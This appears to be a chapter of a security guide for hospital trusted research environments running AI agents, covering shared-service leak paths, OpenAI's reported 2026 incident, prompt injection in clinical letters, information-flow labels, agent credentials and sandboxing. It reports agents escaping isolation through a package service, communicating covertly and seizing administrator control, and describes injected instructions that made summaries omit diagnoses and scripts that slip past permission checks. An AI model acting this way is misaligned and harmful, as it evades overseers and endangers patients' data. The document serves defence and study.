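The administrator granted only 40 permissions, one for each project. Each looks harmless, but together they let the stroke study exchange files with 39 other teams, which nobody decided to allow. Adding another project would take one more permission and create 40 more pairs of projects that could exchange files.

Dividing the folder into eight, each shared by five projects, would cut the number of pairs to 80, because each group of five contains ten pairs. The number falls to zero if each project has its own folder, or if all projects can read the common folder but only the operator can write to it.

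Most of the 780 pairs would probably never matter with human users, since a researcher has little reason to look through strangers' folders. But an agent searching for a missing file may list everything it can open and read whatever looks relevant.

SATRE already restricts shared file stores to the members of one project, but services that nobody thinks of as storage can also hold text. If the package mirror accepts uploads from workspaces, all 40 projects can write to it and read from it, so each of the 780 pairs of projects can again exchange text. Operators should therefore check whether each service lets one project write something that another can read.

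### Closing the path through each service

The safest design for a package mirror is a fixed snapshot. The operator downloads an approved set of packages on a machine that no workspace can reach, scans them, and copies them to a server with no internet connection. Workspaces can read from the server but cannot write to it. This removes the path to the internet and stops projects from leaving files for one another. A server that only serves stored files has fewer features that can go wrong than one that fetches packages, accepts uploads and manages accounts.

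The stroke team has to wait for someone to add any package missing from the snapshot, and security fixes have to wait for the next version. A monthly snapshot with a faster route for urgent fixes would suit most statistical work, which relies on a fairly stable set of packages.

File stores need boundaries between projects as well as between people. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers high-performance computing clusters, which many research groups share. Administrators typically organise files by user. If a researcher belongs to three projects, an agent running under that researcher's name can open the data for all three, although the stroke study needs only one project's data.

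Each project should have its own store. A workspace for a stroke study should mount (attach as a folder) only that study's store, even if the researcher also works on diabetes. Mounting the source data as read-only prevents the agent from overwriting it, and a second, writable folder holds the agent's scripts and results. Lists of diagnosis codes and other shared material can go in a folder that only the operator can change.

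A code repository can expose patient data because its history keeps every version. If the agent saves a script with a patient's admission date in a comment, deleting the comment later leaves the date in the earlier version. Many repositories can also run scripts automatically after each change, often on a different machine that may have wider network access than the workspace. Each project should have its own repository, and these scripts should run inside the workspace under the same network rules. If the hospital mirrors public source code, workspaces should be able to read the mirror but not write to it. The stroke team would then need to submit a request through the airlock to publish its code.

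If projects share a database server, an administrator's mistake in one permission could expose another project's records. Some databases can also read files on their server or query other databases, so an agent with no connection to the main record system might still reach it through the study database. The stroke team should get a separate database with a copy of only the fields it needs, and the operator should turn off links to other servers. The agent needs to read the tables but not change them, and it can write intermediate results to a scratch area.

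Larger TREs often add a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Li and colleagues warn that a scheduler may place jobs from different projects on the same machine, where they can share a temporary folder. A job may also run on a machine with looser network rules than the workspace that submitted it. To keep projects separate, the operator can reserve each machine for one project while a job runs, give the job a private temporary folder, and erase the folder afterwards. Every machine in the pool should apply the network rules of the project whose job it is running. The queue should show a project only its own jobs, because job names are free text and could contain sensitive information.

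TREs in the cloud also have an identity service, which gives programs temporary permission to use storage, databases and other cloud functions. The workspace's firewall may not help much if the agent can get permission to change it. The workspace's identity should therefore not have permission to change network settings, and the operator should block the identity service wherever the project doesn't need it. The operator should also limit private links to cloud storage to a list of named stores. Otherwise, a link meant for the stroke study's files might reach someone else's storage.

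The model server is the hardest service to close off, because the agent has to send it whatever it is working on. Li and colleagues point out that when the model runs outside the organisation, this connection is encrypted, approved and busy, so network monitors can't easily distinguish a stolen record from a normal prompt. They propose limiting how much data each task may send.

Volume limits would do little to protect the stroke study. If each of the 8,000 records takes 200 characters, the whole table is 1.6 million characters. An agent that makes 100 calls to the model with 50,000 characters in each sends 5 million characters in normal use, so a limit that allowed the agent to work would also allow the whole table through. Volume limits would be more useful for a project with large scans, where a single image might exceed a day's allowance.

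Running the model inside the workspace avoids the problem. Failing that, each project could have its own model server, but 40 projects would then need 40 sets of graphics processors, so most hospitals will share one server among their projects. A shared server should process each request separately and keep no text that another project could retrieve. It should have no web search or other tools, and it should not be able to start connections to the internet or other services. Staff can bring in new models through the same controlled route as packages.

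Separate copies are much cheaper for repositories, file stores and small databases, so there is less excuse for sharing those.

Connections between services also need a default-deny rule, which refuses every connection that nobody has specifically approved. The stroke team's workspace and its five services have 30 possible one-way connections between them (6 × 5). The analysis needs five, from the workspace to each service. The operator should refuse the other 25 unless someone can explain what they are for. The package mirror, for example, has no reason to contact the database.

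Anthropic has adopted similar rules for its own systems. It blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and has retired some shared services. It made most of these changes before its summer incidents, after deciding that its use of agents had outgrown its existing controls.

An operator can also set limits for an individual task. In Li and colleagues' system, these specify which folders an agent may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. Monitoring software checks the agent's behaviour against these limits. In tests, this check alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised the figure to 100%. The attacks that the first check missed suggest that an agent can do harm using only the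 access it has been given. The team designed both the attacks and the defence, so a determined outsider might evade detection more often.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents without direct internet access reached the internet through a shared internal package service in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also used the package service to communicate.

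In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that its network access was limited to installing packages through an internal service. Many TREs would describe their workspaces similarly.

OpenAI's later technical report draws the general lesson. Blocking direct internet access, OpenAI wrote, "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led elsewhere. The company announced several changes to its research infrastructure:

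- Outbound connections can go only to a tightly controlled list of destinations, and the restrictions also cover indirect routes through other services.
- High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that holds cached copies of material needed for specific tasks.
- Untrusted code from a model runs in its own virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network controls.
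- Technical controls aim to stop a program, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

OpenAI designed the new system on the assumption that any single program, service or machine might fail. A TRE that relies on one firewall is exposed if that firewall fails. In the stroke study, a rule on the mirror's own network could add a second layer by refusing outside connections, so that a mistake in the mirror's settings would not by itself open a path to the outside.

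OpenAI also plans to use its own models to keep testing whether the boundaries hold. The announcement includes no results from an outside test of the finished system, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong than of how well the repairs work.

Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told CRN in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that agents need a true air gap, meaning no network connection to anything outside. Researchers log in to most TREs remotely, so the whole environment can't work this way. But an operator could copy one project's data, an open-weight model and a set of packages onto a machine with no network connection, and ask researchers to use it on site. This would be inconvenient, so it would make sense only for exceptionally sensitive records.

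### Hacking tests and data cleaning

OpenAI's agents were doing something very different from preparing hospital data. Their task was to find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. It had also given some of them far more reasoning time than its customers can buy, and the agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in the unauthorised communication.

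Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. By contrast, an agent recoding smoking status from a survey can finish its task, so it has no particular reason to look for a way out of the workspace.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and harness that serve as safeguards in its commercial coding product. The agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The frequency of bad behaviour in the July tests is therefore weak evidence of how often a data-cleaning agent would misbehave.

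The objection is weaker for the kind of behaviour involved. OpenAI traced the unauthorised communication to training runs in May, before the July hacking tests. In the first message, an agent asked others for a missing file. In another training task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time.

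Both agents were trying to finish a task when something they needed was missing, not to attack an outside company. OpenAI found that this sort of probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were unavailable or faulty. Both conditions are routine in a TRE, where a package may fail to install, a folder may be missing, or a diagnosis list may not have cleared the airlock. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. The stroke team could check that the data and packages are in place before starting a session, and tell the agent to stop and report if anything is missing.

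A TRE also can't assume that it has the safeguards OpenAI had switched off, because those belong to a commercial service. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has to supply its own instructions and harness, and may have no second model reviewing risky actions unless it installs one. OpenAI's experiment gives some reason to think that careful instructions are worth the small effort, although it did not test open-weight models.

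Even if better instructions greatly reduce how often an agent goes outside its task, some risk remains when agents run often. Suppose better instructions cut the rate from one session in ten to one in a thousand. If each of the hospital's 40 projects ran five sessions a day, an agent would still go outside its task in about one session per working week, on average. The true rate for data cleaning might be far lower, but nobody has published one for a TRE.

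Smaller models are less capable of finding new software flaws. Gemma 4 31B, which did best in the data-preparation tests, would probably struggle to repeat what OpenAI's research model did. That protection may not last, since OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable capabilities soon. An agent also needs very little skill to read a folder that someone left open. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found models exploiting various configuration mistakes in their test environments, though none compromised an outside system.

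### What a TRE should copy

If a workspace in a TRE can reach a mirror and the mirror can reach the internet, an agent that misunderstands its task could use that path, and so could an intruder using a researcher's account. Operators can close the path without knowing why an agent might use it.

TREs can close off access to the internet more easily than an AI company can. OpenAI runs many kinds of research tasks, some of which need live material from the internet. The stroke team needs R or Python, a few dozen packages and its own data. A fixed snapshot of the software would meet nearly all of its needs, and the operator could list every permitted connection on one page.

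Few TREs could copy OpenAI's continuous testing or round-the-clock security staff. A small operator would do better to remove connections than to buy software to monitor them. It can also rerun the script that tests the workspace's boundaries whenever someone adds or updates a service.

OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect customer data, and the most serious damage was to systems outside the company. In a TRE, by contrast, the sensitive records are already on the internal network, so an agent could cause a reportable breach by opening the diabetes team's folder, without using the internet. Operators should therefore give paths between projects at least as much attention as paths to the outside.

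If a hospital has time to make only one change, the package mirror is the best place to start. Every project uses it, and few people think of it as a security risk. If the mirror fetches packages and accepts uploads, replacing it with a read-only snapshot would close a path to the internet and 780 possible paths between projects.

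## Hidden instructions in research data

Closing the paths between services limits where an agent can act, but does not control what it reads. A stroke study contains a lot of text that the researcher did not write. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, if a discharge letter contains a sentence telling software to copy the patient list to another folder, an agent summarising the letter may copy the list using the researcher's permissions.

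### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older one, SQL injection. There, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

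A language model does not separate instructions from data. The researcher's request, the harness's instructions and the discharge letter all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words), and the model predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour the user's request, but nothing in how it works guarantees that it will. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises setting fixed limits on what the whole system can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

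### Where untrusted text enters a TRE

When a data controller approves the dataset, it decides that the stroke team may read the letters. Nobody has checked the 8,000 letters for sentences that a model might follow as instructions. Approved data can therefore still be untrusted, meaning that an agent should not take instructions from it.

| Text the agent may read | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
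| Clinical notes | Hospital staff, other hospitals, patients whose words a doctor quoted |
| Free-text survey answers | Any participant |
| File and column names | Whoever exported the data |
| Package documentation | Outside developers |
| Code and comments | Earlier users of the repository, or a public project |

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes how an attack can work without help from inside. An outside contributor plants hidden instructions in the data, and an analyst later triggers them with an ordinary request. A survey participant could do this through an answer, but would have to guess that an agent would someday read it.

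Software offers more places to hide instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists project documentation, source code comments and command output among the places where a coding agent can pick them up. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that a comment people cannot see when a browser displays a page is still in the raw file, which is what most agents read. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that edited set-up instructions could lead agents to install packages from an untrusted source. A fixed package snapshot mostly removes that danger because the workspace cannot reach the untrusted source.

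Clinical notes also contain many innocent instructions, such as "repeat bloods on Tuesday" or "copy this letter to the GP". *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that a harmless request to a human reader is not an injection, although it reads like one. An agent could act on such a sentence by mistake, and a filter could flag it as an attack.

### Three conditions for a leak

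A biomedical researcher's guide, *Building With AI Coding Agents While Keeping Your Data Safe*, uses a test from the programmer Simon Willison. An agent is dangerous when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions should prevent data theft.

The stroke team's workspace meets the first two conditions, and the study would be impossible without them. Network isolation may not fully remove the third. The guide warns that an attacker can misuse even approved destinations, and a TRE workspace has three of them.

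An agent could put patient details in a file that it submits for release through the airlock. Shared services can carry text to other projects unless the operator has closed those paths. Information can also leave through the researcher, who reads the agent's report and may repeat its findings or act on its advice outside the TRE. No firewall covers that route, and a planted instruction can cause the report to mislead someone even if no data is stolen.

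In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested how visible such manipulation is. They hid instructions in discharge letters from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of hospital records, and asked Gemma 3 27B to summarise the letters. One hidden "style guide" instructed the model to be reassuring, and the summaries left out diagnoses. A second model that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of 50. Two physicians judged a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those with omissions.

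The second model did not receive the letters. A researcher who compared each summary with its source would do better, but nobody is likely to do that for 8,000 patients. If the stroke team used an agent to extract diagnoses from the letters, planted text could change the study's results without any data leaving the workspace.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through each operation, and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. It does not try to recognise malicious text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that does this for agents. A program outside the model applies the rules, so text that persuades the model does not change them.

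Each label has two parts. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each part:

- **Trust:** the result is untrusted if either input is untrusted.
- **Readers:** only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Suppose Amara, Ben and Chloe may read the hospital letters, while Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a linked social care file. Only Ben and Chloe may read a table made from both:

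{Amara, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

Language models make labelling less precise, because nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced an answer. FIDES therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. It then checks each proposed action against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows an action with consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows data to be sent to a destination only if everyone with access to that destination is allowed to read the data.

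### One letter and a shared folder

Suppose the hospital still has a folder that all 40 projects can open. A researcher asks the agent to read stroke patients' discharge letters, find which patients also had an irregular heartbeat, and save a table in the project's own file store. One letter contains an instruction to copy the patient list to the shared folder.

1. The researcher's request is trusted, so the session starts as trusted.
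2. The agent loads the patient list from the database. The list contains only numbers and dates, so the operator has labelled it trusted. Its readers are the stroke team.
3. The agent opens the letter, which is untrusted and has the same readers. The whole session is now untrusted.
4. The model follows the planted sentence and proposes copying the list to the shared folder.
5. The program refuses. The session is untrusted, which breaks the trusted-action rule, and members of 39 other projects can read the folder, which breaks the permitted-flow rule.
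6. The agent goes back to its task and asks to save the table in the stroke team's store. The permitted-flow rule allows this, because only the stroke team can read that store.

The last step would fail if the operator applied the trusted-action rule to every save, because the agent has read an untrusted letter. Operators therefore have to choose rules for each tool. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool send data out if it passes either rule. They reason that a user who asks for a release in a trusted session probably means it. That makes sense for someone's own email, but researchers in a TRE have no authority to share patient records with other projects. The permitted-flow rule should therefore always apply there, except when results are released through the airlock. Publication gives the data new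 readers, which a human output checker has to approve.

FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The harness stores each letter under a name and shows the planning model only the name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and answers one question. The harness can restrict that answer to yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction, so the operator may let the planning model see it.

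The planted sentence could still change a yes to a no for the patient whose letter contains it. If the second model reads one letter at a time, that makes one value in 8,000 wrong. If it reads 100 letters in one prompt, a single letter could corrupt all 100 answers.

### What the labels cost and what they miss

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. A basic agent running GPT-4o, now an old model, carried out 152 of the attacks. With the rules switched on, none succeeded. But the rules also cut the basic agent's completion rate without attacks from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four kinds of task. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model raised the rate to 50%.

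Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The stroke team's analysis plan is a similar file. A person can read the plan once and mark it as trusted, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. They also told the agent the rules so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Endorsement suits a short plan or a data dictionary, but not thousands of letters.

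Rules that apply only to sharing may interfere less with an agent's work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels private records by their origin and checks every attempt to write or share. The system leaked at most 3.3% of private items across the tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The attackers used misleading requests rather than hidden instructions, so the results are better evidence about accidental sharing than about prompt injection.

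Labels become less precise when agents write code. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read, which for a script that can open any file in the workspace means every file. The labels would stay useful if letters and numerical tables were kept in separate folders and each script could open only one of them.

Labels also have to be correct. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A TRE should treat unlabelled data as untrusted. Even correct labels do not stop every leak, because someone who can see which actions an agent takes may learn something from its choices. A letter can also still make a summary misleading.

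A simpler version of the same idea is to remove every tool an injection could use before the agent reads anything untrusted, and never give it back. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this prevents planted text from making the agent leak anything the task would not have disclosed anyway. Removing the tools later leaves a gap in which the agent can act on what it has read. The stroke team's agent should therefore lose access to the shared folder before it opens the first letter.

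The proof assumes that the agent's plan is fixed before it reads untrusted text and that each injection triggers only one action. The stroke team's agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the guarantee does not cover it, although removing the tools early is still sensible.

### A layer-by-layer test of outside controls

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, by Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (November 2026), measured what several outside controls add when an operator combines them. The team generated 2,000 artificial requests. Of these, 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds, 555 were requests that the system should allow, and the rest were harmless but broke an access rule. Each request was a structured record listing details such as the user's role, the tool and the target, rather than text for a model to read.

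The team ran the same requests through six sets of controls. A "tenant" is one customer on a shared system, much like one project in a TRE. Attestation checks that a machine is running the expected code before it does the work.

| Controls | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions based on role | 67.4% | 0% |
| Role permissions, limited to the user's own tenant | 72.3% | 0% |
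| Outside policy with a risk score | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| Policy and signed credentials | 75.3% | 4.7% |
| Policy and attestation | 75.3% | 4.7% |
| All of the above | 75.3% | 4.7% |

The tenant rule worked best. It stopped all 91 attempts to reach another tenant's data, compared with 38 for role permissions alone, and refused no legitimate requests. A TRE can get the same benefit by tying every request to one project.

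Signed credentials and attestation each stopped only eight more attacks, all involving compromised credentials. They look redundant in the table because the generator always paired a bad credential with a tampered machine. When the team separated the two faults across ten sets of requests, signed credentials caught 61 of the 92 attacks that had passed the policy, attestation caught 58, and the two together caught all 92.

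None of the control layers was very effective against prompt injection. Role permissions stopped 105 of 206 attacks, and all the controls together stopped 110. The attacks that got through involved requests for a permitted tool within the user's own tenant, so they looked almost the same as ordinary work. Lowering the risk threshold from 75 to 60 raised the share of all attacks stopped to 83.0%, but the system then refused 18.6% of legitimate requests.

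The percentages depend heavily on how the team built the requests, and the same people designed both the attacks and the rules. The test also doesn't measure how well isolation works, because its "isolated" step ran inside the same program, with no real boundary around it.

Ali and colleagues also replayed attacks from AgentDojo through a gateway that allowed an action to affect only destinations that the user had named or that were in the organisation's directory. Risky actions, such as deletion, also needed a matching word in the user's request. The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks (88.9%) and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The replay used no live model, so it does not show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Some of the attacks that got through sent a harmful link to a real colleague. The equivalent in the stroke study would be an attack that put a false finding in a report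 to the right researcher.

### Filters compared with fixed rules

Filters use a model to find or ignore malicious text. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested several on medical exam questions with a misleading passage added. The best existing defences stopped direct commands in one of the systems tested, but often missed a note presented as expert consensus, which contained no command for a filter to find. That note still changed the answer in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another.

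Sakib and colleagues' own defence uses a model to check each clinical judgement against the patient's symptoms and test results. This worked much better, though a planted false blood pressure reading would probably pass as a test result.

The table compares these filters with two sets of fixed rules. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open-weight model. The tests used different tasks and models, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

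| Defence | Successful attacks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, a filter (Sakib and colleagues) | 60.9% → 23.9% | 81.4% → 80.4% of answers correct |
| Checking judgements against findings (Sakib and colleagues) | 60.9% → 7.4% | 81.4% → 81.2% of answers correct |
| Progent, rules on tool calls (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% of tasks completed, under attack |
| FIDES, labels and rules (Costa and colleagues) | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50% of tasks completed, no attack |

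Filters only slightly reduce the useful work an agent can do, but they may perform worse against an attacker who adapts than their test scores suggest. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks broke most of twelve published defences in more than 90% of attempts. An outsider who plants text in a hospital letter cannot watch the result and try again, but if the hospital uses an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and practise on it.

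A hospital that runs an open-weight model can also inspect the model's internal activity. Hauke and colleagues translated that activity into words and had a second model read them. This exposed 49 of the 50 omissions caused by the hidden style guide, but only 7 of 50 cases in which a better-disguised instruction promoted a particular drug.

For the stroke study, fixed rules should decide where data can go, because a mistake there could expose thousands of patients. The rules can be strict without hindering the agent much, since it needs to write to only one project's store. Filters are more useful for checking the content of summaries and extracted variables, which the rules don't cover. If a filter flags a letter, a person should read it before anyone excludes it. Letters full of instructions to colleagues may well be about the sickest patients, and dropping them automatically would bias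 the study.

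## Agent identity and permissions

A rule such as "only the stroke team may write to this database" works only if the TRE can identify who or what sent each request. When a researcher starts an agent in the stroke workspace, a request to the database could come from the researcher or the agent. The operator has to decide whether to treat the two differently.

Agent identity comes under "safe people" in the Five Safes. Operators can vet a researcher once and rely on that judgement for months, because the researcher remains the same person. An agent consists of a model, standing instructions (its system prompt) and tools. Someone who swaps the model or edits the prompt has in effect brought in a new user under the old name. The operator therefore has to approve a particular combination and be able to recognise it later.

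### The researcher's account or a separate one

The easiest arrangement is to run the agent under Amara's account. Li and colleagues describe how an agent run this way on a supercomputer inherits the user's login tickets, the keys that open connections to other machines, and the right to submit jobs. In a TRE it would usually also inherit the right to send files to the airlock. If the agent followed a planted instruction, it could do anything Amara can do without breaking an access rule.

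The alternative is to give the agent its own account, which the operator links to Amara and to the stroke study.

| | Agent uses Amara's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything Amara can open | Only what the operator grants for the task |
| Audit record | "Amara read the readmissions table" | "The stroke cleaning agent, started by Amara, read the readmissions table" |
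| Responsibility | Amara answers for every action, including those she never saw | Amara answers for the task she set, and the operator for the access it granted |
| Suspension | Locks Amara out too | Stops only the agent |

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) lets agents use the researcher's account on its Alps supercomputer. Under CSCS's *Using coding agents on Alps*, users are responsible for anything their agents do. Any computing jobs the agents start are charged to the users' projects, and CSCS takes no responsibility for files that agents delete or data they pass to outside model providers.

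That policy is clear and gives users a reason to be careful, but it would work less well in a hospital. If the operator leaves the diabetes team's folder open and Amara's agent reads it, the operator made the mistake and Amara may not know about it. The audit record would still name only her, creating the same confusion that borrowed accounts did at UK Biobank.

Separate accounts can go wrong too. Suppose the hospital creates a single cleaning agent for all 40 projects. Its account can open all 40 sets of data, so a diabetes researcher could ask it for the stroke table. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy: it has more access than the person instructing it, who can use it to get round their own limits. To prevent this, the operator can grant an agent only what passes three tests at once:

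agent's access = what Amara may do ∩ what the stroke study may do ∩ what the task needs.

Least privilege means limiting access to what the present task needs. Amara is allowed to read stroke and diabetes data and send files to the airlock. The stroke study is allowed to use only stroke data, which includes the discharge letters. Her agent's task is to clean three tables, so it gets access to only those. If Amara leaves the study, she and her agent both lose access.

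### Credentials that expire the same day

To use its account, the agent needs a credential, which is a key or token that proves who it is or what it may do. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way to issue credentials to agents that work across organisations. Each agent signs its requests with its own private key. The organisation that runs the agent issues a certificate stating the agent's identifier, organisation and role, and when the certificate expires. Before the receiving organisation's agent runs, a separate program checks the signature, the certificate's issuer and expiry date, and whether the certificate has been withdrawn.

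Nguyen and Husain tested the design on simulated organisations with university-style offices, such as admissions and financial aid. They ran most attacks 75 times, using five models and five wordings. Without the identity check, the agents refused in only 20% of trials when an outsider with no credentials asked for a student's grades. With the check, every attempt failed. Attempts using an expired certificate failed 54% of the time without a date check, because some models happened to refuse, and always failed when the date was checked. Most of the models tested were older and small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Current models might refuse more often, but a check in ordinary code doesn't depend on which model the hospital uses.

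Short expiry times are particularly useful for agents because agents produce a lot of text in which a key can be left, including scripts, error messages and the history of a code repository. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, guidance from the courts service of England and Wales, forbids developers from putting secrets into prompts and advises them to assume that prompts and tool logs may be kept. If the stroke agent's key lasted a year, a copy left in a script could still work months later, whereas a key issued for a four-hour session would be useless by the next morning.

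The issuer has to sign the certificate's expiry date. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the date was stored outside the signed data, so someone able to edit the certificate could have extended it. They say a full system should sign the date.

If each of the hospital's 40 projects ran five sessions a day, the operator would need 200 credentials daily, so a program would have to issue them. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem, since all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds in Nguyen and Husain's test. Deciding what each credential should allow takes much longer, but a project can reuse the same list of permissions for every session of the same task.

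### When an agent hands on its work

Amara delegates a task to the agent, and the agent may delegate part of it to a batch job or a second agent. Systems usually handle this with a signed token that lists the permitted actions and an expiry time. Each handover should pass on the same permissions or fewer.

CSCS warns that a sandbox, a restricted space in which a program runs, normally covers only the machine where the agent is running. If the agent submits a job to the scheduler, the job runs on another machine, outside the sandbox and with full access to the user's account. An agent that cannot open a folder directly could therefore submit a job that opens it.

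CSCS lists two early-stage tools that intercept job submissions and put each job in a sandbox. Neither covers jobs that an agent submits through FirecREST, another route to the same machines. Giving the agent a separate account is simpler, because its jobs then run under that account rather than Amara's. The account's limits apply on every machine that checks account permissions, however the job was submitted.

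Delegation between agents also needs a record of where a request began. In one of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, an agent at one organisation told an agent at another to mark a student as graduated. Both agents had valid identities. A rule that blocked writing records at another organisation's request raised the share of attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. The rule applied only when an agent called the tool for writing to the database, which did not always happen.

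In a TRE, the stroke agent should not be able to get the diabetes data by asking the diabetes team's agent for it. The second agent would need to check the permissions of whoever made the original request as well as its own.

### Permissions for one cleaning task

Suppose Amara wants the agent to turn the records of arrivals, treatments and readmissions into one table for analysis. She expects this to take an afternoon. The operator could issue these permissions:

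| Resource | Access | How long | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals, treatments and readmissions tables | Read | 4 hours | Database |
| Discharge letters and all other tables | None | – | Database |
| Scratch area of the database | Read and write | 4 hours | Database |
| Folder of diagnosis codes | Read | 4 hours | Operating system |
| Agent's working folder | Read and write | 4 hours | Operating system |
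| Amara's home folder and login keys | None, and hidden | – | Operating system |
| R and Python | Run | 4 hours | Operating system |
| Package mirror | Download | First 15 minutes | Network |
| Model server | Send prompts and receive replies | 4 hours | Network and model server |
| Code repository | Read, and write to a separate branch | 4 hours | Repository |
| Job scheduler, airlock, other projects and the internet | None | – | Network |

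The agent can't read the letters because it doesn't need them for this task. Excluding them protects the most revealing records and removes most of the text in which someone could plant an instruction. If the team later wants diagnoses from the letters, a different agent with its own permissions can extract them.

The agent can save code only to its own branch of the repository, which keeps its changes separate from the main version. Amara reviews them before adding them to the main version. The agent cannot use the airlock, so a person decides which results to submit. It has no access to the scheduler because cleaning 8,000 patients' records doesn't require a cluster.

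Access to the mirror ends after 15 minutes because the agent should install its packages at the start. But if the agent needs another package two hours later, Amara will have to ask for the connection to be reopened. An operator with a fixed, read-only snapshot could reasonably leave access open for the whole session.

The first version of a permission table will often be wrong. The stroke team wants to know which patients returned to hospital within a year, so the agent needs dates of death to identify those who died before they could return. None of its three tables contains those dates. Refusing the agent's request for them delays the work a little but exposes an omission in the team's plan. To shorten such delays, the operator could let Amara add any table that the data controller has already approved for the study. Any other table would still need a new application.

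### Settings in the agent program

The permission table doesn't rely on the agent program to enforce anything. Most agent programs have their own permission settings, which typically let the agent work in one folder and require it to ask the user before doing anything else. These settings are easy to switch on, and an operator might mistake them for a security boundary.

CSCS explains why they are not one, using the example of OpenCode, an agent program without a built-in sandbox. OpenCode checks for writes outside the agent's working folder, but CSCS warns that this "provides no guarantees" because an agent can still write elsewhere through a script. In the stroke study, that could happen as follows:

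1. The agent tries to save a table in a folder shared with other projects, and OpenCode blocks it.
2. The agent writes an R script in its own folder, which the settings allow.
3. The agent runs the script, which the settings also allow.
4. The script saves the table in the shared folder. OpenCode checked the command that started R, but not what R did next.

The agent need not be trying to evade the rule. It might have copied the folder's address from a colleague's old script.

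The operating system can block the last step because every program on the machine, including R, needs its permission to open a file. Some agent programs use this protection. According to CSCS, OpenAI's Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default. Claude Code has a sandbox that users can turn on for shell commands, but its own file tools and any connected tool servers run outside it. Before relying on a product's sandbox, an operator therefore needs someone to check which actions it covers.

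### Confinement by the operating system

CSCS recommends combining permission settings with a sandbox. One of its examples uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the machine's files. The sample settings let the agent write only to its working folder, an output folder and a private temporary folder. They also hide the folder that holds the user's login keys by putting an empty one in its place.

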